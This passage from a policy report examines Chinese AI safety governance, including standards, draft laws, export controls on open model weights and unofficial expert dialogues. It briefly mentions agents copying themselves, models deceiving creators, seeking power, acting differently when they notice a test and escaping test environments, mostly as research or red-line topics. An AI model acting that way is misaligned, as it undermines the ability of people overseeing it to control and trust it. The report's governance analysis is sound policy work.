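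Zhou is a promising choice because the laboratory has helped publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and has tested whether AI agents try to copy themselves. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But the priorities TC260 published four days later were closer to everyday business. They covered how to grade the risks of applications and measure companies' safety capability, as well as human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Agents have since received the most attention. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report proposing eight standards for agent security, six of them priorities for the next year or two. The report includes limits on agents' autonomy and provisions for human intervention, but mostly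 addresses data leaks and misuse of tools.

Zhou also suggested exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results between countries. Governments already do this for many traded goods, accepting a foreign laboratory's test results without repeating the tests. For AI, countries would need to agree on a method, trust each other's laboratories and report results in the same form. They would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. China and Singapore, for example, could accept the same score for a model's hacking ability and still set different rules for releasing it.

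A Chinese laboratory that reported a falsely low score would risk exposure within days of publishing the model's weights. Before publication, when a test could still stop the release, foreigners would have to trust the Chinese result. Trust would be even harder in the other direction, because an American developer is unlikely to submit an unreleased model for testing under a system in which China's police and security agencies help write the standards. Governments may also want to keep some hacking and biology tests secret, because the questions could help an attacker. Mutual recognition is still only an idea, and a small trial with a published model and a non-secret test would be a sensible start.

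### The Cybersecurity Law and the draft AI laws

China has no general AI law, but in October 2025 it added an article on AI, Article 20, to its Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is binding law in form, but it states government intentions and gives developers no new duties. AI Safety in China describes this as typical of Beijing's habit of adding AI provisions to existing laws.

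Two groups of scholars have proposed more ambitious rules. One, led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has outlined a fourth version of its model AI law, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and take technical measures against "extreme safety risks", including catastrophes that begin with loss of control. The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, wants a legal framework with frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas, which improves the chances that any eventual law will cover these dangers. But these are experts' drafts, and it is unclear whether the government will pass a general AI law.

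A proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University suits open-weight models better. They argue that open models do not urgently need regulation but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. China has no adequate system for assessing the risks of open models or tracking how they spread, so they want a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would do both. The centre would sort models into three tiers by capability and how far they can spread. The top tier would be for models that would pose serious threats if used maliciously.

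Alibaba's Fu Hongyu, a co-author of the *Science* article, prefers lighter rules. Fu argues that open communities find flaws faster and do more transparent safety research, and that the law should divide responsibility among developers, platforms and users according to risk. This argument is stronger for ordinary bugs, which outsiders can find and fix, than for dangerous abilities, because a community that discovers one cannot recall the released model. The *Science* article recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

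### Are standards common ground?

Sheehan and Singer argue that China's AI policy community sees standards and model evaluations as the way to achieve both development and safety. Experts can revise standards quickly and write them with the companies, without burdensome new laws. Foreign governments could discuss standards with China without a treaty, and Chinese and foreign work now covers some of the same subjects. Version 2.0 also seems to reflect what TC260 believes, since it was probably not written to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it at China's own cybersecurity week even though the United Nations was about to meet.

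One serious objection is that Chinese standards serve political control. The filing tests support this, and a foreign government could not adopt them without adopting the censorship. The objection is weaker for tests of whether a model can exploit a browser flaw or guide someone through making a toxin, because the results do not depend on politics. Countries could share tests like these without adopting the rest of each other's rules.

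The other objection is that standards are a way to gain market influence. China Policy describes Beijing as working to increase its influence in international open-source bodies, and Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain safety risk, so talks about safety standards could easily turn into talks about chips. However, American and European companies also try to shape standards to their advantage. China's commercial interest is a reason to examine each proposal closely, but a sound test for biological risk would be useful whoever proposed it.

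Shared tests are therefore the most plausible common ground, and hacking, where Chinese developers have already started to take precautions, is the easiest area to begin with. Even a good test would not by itself oblige an open-weight developer to do anything. Beijing would have to require companies to test their models with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights, and decide which results should stop a release. The CAC already makes companies test their chatbots before launch, so it has a procedure to build on.

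## Export controls as a limit on releasing weights

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed what seems to be the country's first rule on publishing a powerful model's weights. The rule falls under trade law rather than the CAC's regulations. It would add the most capable models to a list of technologies that companies need permission to export. A developer would need a licence to publish such a model but would normally get one automatically. Some Chinese scholars and officials had considered much stricter limits earlier in the year.

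### From a court roundtable to the commerce ministry

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Cheung and Wang describe them as follows:

- Basic and general-purpose open-source technology would only need a filing with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
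- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or be open only in a limited way within strict bounds.

Chen sorts technology by its importance to the state, whereas another scholar, Huang Li, would sort models by the harm they could do. Huang wants a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

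Both schemes could restrict too many models. Almost any good coding model can find some software flaws, so Huang's list, read literally, would have barred Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and probably many weaker models. Chen's top level could include a valuable but harmless model. Even so, the idea of tiers spread quickly, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining it to the public.

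Officials had already begun closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the start of the talks to June, around the time Washington briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. MOFCOM led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options discussed ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, which is close to Chen's scheme.

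Published accounts of the talks describe several further ideas. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, mentions tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, or training another model on their answers. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials might make leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for AI start-ups. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* summarises a narrower limit that people involved in the talks described, under which foreigners could still use the models as a service but could no longer download the weights.

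A ban on foreign downloads would have harmed ByteDance, whose main models are closed, less than Z.ai, which relies on open weights to reach American customers. MOFCOM said in October that it had listened to the main companies before publishing its draft, which is much milder than the July options. Industry objections may explain the change, but so might Xi's endorsement of open source on 17 July.

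### What the October draft covers

On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. According to MOFCOM's explanation of its July 2025 revision of the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology freely but must register the contract.

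The prohibited AI technologies are mostly specialised. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) also lists technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

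A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said more simply that the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. This is misleading if it suggests that the draft prohibits China's best models. "Core" and "important" describe how sensitive the training data is, so the draft would not prohibit a leading model trained on ordinary public text on this ground.

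It would probably be restricted, however. 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the thresholds in the draft's annex. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
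- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

For many Chinese models, the first condition is the hardest to meet. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for a model's main training run at

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time, would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 520 trillion tokens. By comparison, 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives 36 trillion for the Qwen-based model released in Singapore. Newer models are larger and get more training afterwards, but total size and ranking are still likely to catch them first.

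荣智慧 finds that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The thresholds therefore cover the flagship models of several leading developers, whether or not those models are particularly dangerous.

The draft sets separate thresholds for agents, and a system that meets any one of them is covered. One is the ability to break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the subtasks. Others are coordinating at least 60 agents at once and choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time. 荣智慧 expects that workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could be covered. The draft also restricts some chip designs, technology for large computing clusters, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

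What the developer has to do depends on how the model reaches foreigners. MOFCOM's spokesperson went through the main routes in answers that Xinhua reported the same day:

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on other foreign servers | Covered, needs a licence |
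| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence can apply |
| First publication as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

With an automatic licence, MOFCOM said, exporters could "basically" go ahead as soon as they had reported the export.

Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The requirement covers exports already under way and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Exporters have to state the technology and its recipient, destination, use and expected value. They also have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

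### Publishing a top-ranked model

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters, using less than 10²⁶ operations. It believes the model is one of the best in the world and wants to publish the weights.

The developer first has to decide whether the model is restricted, which depends entirely on its ranking, but it is unclear which ranking would count. Arena measures what users prefer and CAISI measures success on difficult tasks, so they could easily put different models in tenth place. An unreleased model may not appear on any public leaderboard. The developer would then have to rank it using its own tests, and could choose tests that put it eleventh and so outside the restriction.

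The model's hacking ability is a bigger problem. A model that writes good software can usually write malicious software too. If MOFCOM counts such a model as malicious-code technology, its export is prohibited and the automatic licence presumably does not apply. If the term covers only tools built for the purpose, the model is restricted but not prohibited. The narrow reading is more likely, because the broad one could stop the open release of most good coding models, and MOFCOM says it wants to encourage open release. But its spokesperson expressed concern about AI that can generate and modify malicious code on its own, which a strong general-purpose agent might be able to do.

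If the model is only restricted, the developer can start selling API access to foreigners immediately. The draft would therefore not hinder a staged release like Z.ai's.

A developer would need the automatic licence to publish its weights, because the exemption for public technology covers only technology *already* in the public domain. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) confirms that this licence is meant for open-source releases. It is not clear whether officials could refuse or delay it. It is also unclear whether a developer could avoid it by first posting the weights on a Chinese site and then calling them public. The sensible answer is that posting weights where foreigners can download them is itself the export, and the final text should make this explicit.

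The interim duty suits open-weight releases even less. An open licence lets people abroad use the model, so publishing the weights arguably counts as licensing technology for foreign use. But the company cannot name the recipient or the destination, because anyone anywhere can download the weights. The officials who designed the registration probably had ordinary technology deals in mind.

Once the weights are public, foreign companies can host them and Chinese companies can help install them abroad without a licence. Export controls would still cover an improved version that the developer has kept private.

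### Does the draft close the door?

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October essay by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. There is a good case for this reading. Because the top-ten condition ranks models against each other, it would not go out of date as they improve, and every Chinese model near the frontier would need the state's permission before release. That permission would be automatic for now, but MOFCOM could revise the catalogue to end automatic approval or move a class of models to the prohibited list. It has already discussed going further. Companies unsure how officials will interpret the hacking provisions may also hold models back without being told to.

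AI Safety in China took the opposite view in the title of an October briefing, calling the controls "not the end of open weight". 荣智慧 agrees that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro face no real restriction. That is true, but those weights were already public, so it is weak evidence about whether the next release will be restricted. MOFCOM's express support for open release and its promise of automatic licences are better evidence.

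Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It did so in early November, when the registration duty was in force and the consultation was still open. People's Daily calls the model the largest open model in the world by parameter count, which puts it well above the draft's size threshold. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after announcing the model, the same gap as with K3, so the draft does not seem to have slowed it down. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release.

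The consultation closed on 15 November. Six days later People's Daily (人民日报), the Communist Party's main newspaper, celebrated K3.1 Pro and reported that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. This coverage would be odd if the leadership were about to stop such releases. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

The optimists are right that the current draft leaves nearly all open release alone, but the pessimists are also right that it would give the government a procedure for stopping a release, which the government now lacks. How much that matters depends on whether officials ever use the procedure. K3.1 Pro was not a hard test of whether they would, because Moonshot had deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

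### Protecting technology and reducing risk

MOFCOM gave safety reasons for the AI controls. It said attackers could use malicious-code tools against critical infrastructure, and that non-state groups with such tools could endanger humanity as well as China. It also wanted to keep AI under human control. Foreign safety researchers share some of these aims.

But much of the draft looks designed to keep valuable technology in China. 荣智慧 traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Two of the three situations that now require registration, a transfer of ownership abroad and a change to foreign control, closely match the Manus sale. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's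 most advanced technologies.

Size, expense and high ranking are suitable thresholds for a rule against losing know-how, but a rule against misuse should cover any model that can do serious harm. A small model specialised in biology could fall below all three of the general thresholds and still help someone make a pathogen. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits. But none of the model thresholds that 荣智慧 describes measures whether an AI system could teach those techniques.

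Hacking is the exception, because the draft names the dangerous ability itself. If MOFCOM applied the malicious-code ban to general-purpose models above some level of hacking skill, it could keep the most dangerous ones from spreading. This would reduce the risk to other countries even if Beijing did it only to protect Chinese systems. But export controls would still leave the developer free to use the model in China, where an accident or loss of control could also begin.

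MOFCOM also promises extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for capacity-building and shared rule-making. This makes sense as diplomacy but offers little protection against misuse, because a hacking tool is no safer in a member country than elsewhere.

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight models, proposes basing how open a release is on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. China could move towards this without a new law by making the automatic licence depend on the results of tests of the model's hacking and biological capabilities. The procedure would at least give the government notice before a developer releases the weights.

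Choosing the pass mark would be difficult. The Wire China warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some of these judgments may be wrong, and a model that passes a badly set mark spreads around the world.

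## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts

Chinese and foreign experts can discuss danger thresholds for AI models long before their governments are ready to negotiate them. They do so in Track II dialogues, where participants do not speak for their governments. Leading scientists from China and the West have used these dialogues to agree on fairly detailed proposals for open-weight models. But the proposals are not binding, and few of the companies that publish the strongest Chinese models have visibly taken part in the dialogues.

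### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats number dialogue tracks by how official the participants are. On Track I, governments talk to each other. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) places Track 1.5 between formal diplomacy and purely nongovernmental exchange. Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40 people attended the August 2026 meeting, including Chinese officials, scholars and American business figures. In a Track II meeting, any serving officials attend as private individuals, and former officials often do most of the diplomatic work.

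A dialogue series usually has an organiser in each country and foundation funding. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, takes no money from AI companies. Participants would look more like spokespeople if a government or a developer paid for the talks.

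Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets a Chinese researcher criticise Chinese policy, or an American admit that a safeguard failed, without being publicly named. It also prevents outsiders from holding a company to a promise its representative makes.

The dialogues' public results are mostly glossaries, joint papers and signed statements, which organisers sometimes take directly to officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that ideas in China also travel through academics, who often advise the Party's leaders. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has signed several of the scientists' statements and is an outside adviser to the State Council. Other participants later get official roles. Zhou Bowen attended a dialogue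 in Shanghai in July 2025, eight months before TC260 put him in charge of its AI safety working group. These connections give officials a chance to hear an idea, but they don't show that anyone acted on it.

Organisers also have to choose subjects that both sides can safely discuss. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, recommends sharing safety methods that would do little to make a rival's models more capable. Its examples include detecting dangerous behaviour and testing for abilities that could help a system evade oversight.

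### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023. Its founders were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The organisers' page describes the first four meetings, and a fifth followed in 2026.

| Meeting | Main concern | What participants asked for |
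|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Poor preparation for a global AI emergency | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Mandatory safety tests and red lines that outsiders can verify |
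| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Tests, delayed releases, access controls and data filtering |

The Beijing statement proposed the red lines that later meetings built on. They would prohibit developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, or that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The organisers say that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the statement to them the next day. But the red lines need thresholds before anyone can apply them. For example, Kimi K3 has already crossed the red line on cyberattacks if it is read broadly.

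In Venice, the scientists moved the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces this part of the statement. Under its policy for its most capable models, DeepSeek also asks for evidence of safety before release, but its own committee judges that evidence.

The Shanghai statement was more urgent than earlier ones, which had placed most of the danger in the future. It said that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

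The London statement covers open weights in the most detail. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. Under the proposal, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for hacking ability, and a model that reached one would have to be tested and have its release delayed. The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said that delays matter most for open weights because a release is irreversible.

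For biology, the statement asks developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous knowledge out of training data. It says filtering is not a lasting solution by itself but may slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers look for stronger safeguards. It also suggests tiered oversight, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, in which authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems.

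The scientists predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The release of GLM-5.3's weights four months later gives this prediction some support. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's filtering of hacking data resemble the London proposals, but both companies had other reasons to act, and TC260 had recommended excluding some dangerous data the previous September. Nobody has yet adopted the legal compact, the part that would bind a developer.

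The emphasis on misuse in London may have been tactically sound. At WAIC three months later, Asia Society found that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators, while joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

### Brookings, Carnegie and Concordia AI

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have met since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Early in these talks on AI in national security, the teams found that they lacked common definitions and began writing a glossary. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons", at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, and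 published the glossary that August. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides saw risks differently.

Five years of meetings produced a glossary, which governments need before they can agree on tests or report incidents to each other. The teams have also published joint work on military AI, such as *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and co-authors from both delegations. None of this was about open weights, but by mid-2026 R. David Edelman, a longtime American participant, was discussing shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

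The Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer also convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In July 2025, Carnegie, Concordia AI, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI reports that the workshop included people from industry and followed the Chatham House Rule.

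China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Carnegie's Matt Sheehan would also like later talks to include technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. He thinks such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept limits first.

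Concordia AI's forum at WAIC brings foreign scientists together with Chinese laboratories, but it is a public event and so not a Track II dialogue in the strict sense. Concordia AI reports that at one forum, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that attackers could easily defeat existing safety methods, then joined a panel with the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's model safety team. Another speaker proposed devoting 10% of AI research effort to safety and security.

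WAIC also gives foreign scientists unusual access to officials. Around the 2025 conference, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's Party secretary, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official accounts of these meetings contain general statements about balancing development and safety but do not identify the risks discussed.

### Which developers take part

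Z.ai and ByteDance have both taken part in IDAIS. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is on any of the lists. Most of the other Chinese signatories are academics or work for state-backed institutes.

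Western developers are not much better represented. Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the four.

The lists probably understate contact with the companies. IDAIS scientists met unnamed Chinese chief executives in 2024 and unnamed technology executives in 2025. Asia Society researchers saw major Chinese developers take part in workshops and international dialogues at WAIC in 2026, and spoke to laboratory leaders there. Staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek have also co-written a *Science* article on regulation with Chinese legal scholars. So the companies' employees talk to foreigners about safety, but there is little public evidence that anyone with power over model releases has endorsed the dialogues' proposals.

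Moonshot has the least visible involvement in these arrangements. According to Concordia AI, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the Chinese AI Safety Commitments after the original 17 signatories. Those five bring the total to the 22 that CAICT counted in January 2026, so Moonshot had still not signed by then.

Z.ai is also the company that signed the Seoul commitments first, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and delayed GLM-5.3. Zhang Peng was the only chief executive among eight leading developers to endorse a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The dialogues may not explain this record, because a company whose leaders already worried about AI would be more likely to accept the invitations. Attending also did not lead Z.ai to publish the safety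 framework it had promised in Seoul.

### CnAISDA, China's voice abroad

Several of the same experts helped create CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and CCID, another research body under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name uses the term "research network", which describes it better than "association" in the English name.

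Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to the summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute. A network let the government include the main contenders without choosing between them.

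The British and American institutes test frontier models, but CnAISDA showed few signs of doing so when it launched. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and that the government probably supports it mostly because it wants a place in them. This arrangement gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart but places no new requirements on Chinese developers. Experts thus brought the idea of a safety institute to China without the model testing that would have mattered most to open-weight developers.

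The network's official status was unclear for several months. In July 2025, an official from China's state planning agency said that the network's members had set it up with government support, which Concordia AI calls the first public confirmation of that support. This support does not give the network regulatory power, which stays with bodies such as the CAC.

Some CnAISDA members test models themselves. Asia Society considers one of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but found little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's unreleased model. Foreign experts could therefore agree on a good test with CnAISDA's members and still have no way to make DeepSeek submit a model for testing before release.

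### Did experts bring about the nuclear statement?

Supporters of Track II dialogues often cite the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been discussing AI and national security for five years. At an event two months later, Brookings (2025) said that its talks had revealed agreement on this principle and that it was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying that the talks laid the groundwork for the presidents' agreement.

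The dates are well documented, but the claim that the talks influenced the leaders' statement comes mostly from the conveners. Because the meetings were private, even the account of what the experts agreed comes from participants. No negotiator seems to have said publicly that the idea came from the talks, and no public draft seems to show the experts' wording being carried into the leaders' statement.

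Other explanations are at least as plausible. A year before the statement, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China already seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command, and that Washington was pushing hard for norms on military AI. Concordia AI credits the agreement to the governments' own talks in May 2024. The principle was also easy to accept, since neither president would have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

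Track II could still have contributed. The experts had been meeting for four years when Breaking Defense reported China's receptiveness, and they could have helped produce it. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus claims only that Track II channels laid a foundation for direct talks between the governments, which seems about right. The dialogue probably helped each side learn what the other would accept, but there is no good evidence that the statement depended on it.

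The nuclear case is also a poor guide to what experts could achieve on open weights. Each government controls its own nuclear weapons, and no company lost a product when the leaders agreed. A limit on open releases would require Beijing to restrain private companies whose models attract customers and increase China's influence.

### What Chinese experts propose

Three Chinese scholars published proposals around the time of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the US and Chinese governments agreed to restart official AI talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the proposals and notes that they are not official policy but help shape the debate in China.

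Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and would start with narrow problems that China and the United States clearly share. Her suggestions include technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises simulating AI emergencies, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Open weights make this worse, because an attack using a Chinese model could come from anyone who had downloaded it. In September, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

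After Kimi K3 came out, Xiao also hosted a discussion of open models, Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026). It covered the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". The concern about closed benchmarks could lead to disagreement with CAISI over its private tests, because Chinese experts have to take the results on trust.

Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wants to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed procedures for assessing risk. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines for its use there. In September he told China Daily that the governments should decide which departments are responsible and which incidents they must report to each other (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). Incident reporting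 would need a special rule for open-weight models, because the developer may not know that somebody has misused a copy.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most protective of open models. She supports exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation and red-teaming, provided they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States designed alone. She also warns that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, civilian AI and scientific exchange as security threats.

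Cai's warning is reasonable for rules that single out a model because it is open or Chinese, but weaker for rules based on what a model can do. The London statement's hacking thresholds, for instance, would also apply to closed models. Her warning also applies to Beijing's draft export controls, which would cover a top-ranked open model even if it posed no particular danger.

### Are the talks worth having?

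Critics often complain that organisers invite people who already agree with them. A statement by worried scientists is weak evidence of what Chinese officials or engineers think, and Asia Society found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Defenders can reply that some participants hold useful posts. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, which wrote the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, both signed the Shanghai statement. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists Hu alongside staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

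An expert's signature may do little to change their institution's position. Participants in the Shanghai meeting, which ended on 25 July 2025, called for mandatory tests and verifiable red lines. The next day CAICT presented its revised pledge, which contained neither and no longer mentioned "uncontrollable elements". CAICT had presumably settled the text before the meeting, so this is not evidence that anyone ignored the scientists. But CAICT's experts could evidently sign a much stronger statement than their institution was prepared to put to companies.

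Track II participants also have no authority to carry out what they agree on. Kyle Chan of Brookings told China Daily that it "matters a lot" to have official talks with Beijing's approval. But experts can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, and they can keep meeting when officials stop. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams held five more rounds between February 2024 and June 2026, while the governments went about two years without formal talks on AI risks.

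Some critics suspect that the other side comes mainly to gather information, and both sides probably do gather it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials openly recommend official safety talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that argument too. The risk is manageable if experts discuss how to design a test but keep the most dangerous test questions and answers to themselves. Developers of open-weight models also have less to hide, since foreigners can already examine the weights.

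The complaint that the dialogues delay binding limits is harder to answer. Since scientists proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese companies have released R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and no government has made those lines binding. The dialogues probably did not cause this, because neither government put off planned limits to wait for the experts. But the dialogues could still become an excuse for inaction if officials or companies cited attendance as proof that they were dealing with the problem. The next IDAIS statement would be more useful if the people who approve releases at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba signed it, and if it named a score on hacking tests above which they would withhold a model's weights.

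## Agreements between governments

Experts in an unofficial dialogue can recommend that a developer withhold a dangerous model, but only a government can order it to. China and the United States have both joined several agreements on AI since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. None of these agreements restricts publishing model weights. They are also political statements rather than treaties, so a government that ignored one would risk little more than embarrassment.

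### From Bletchley to Lima

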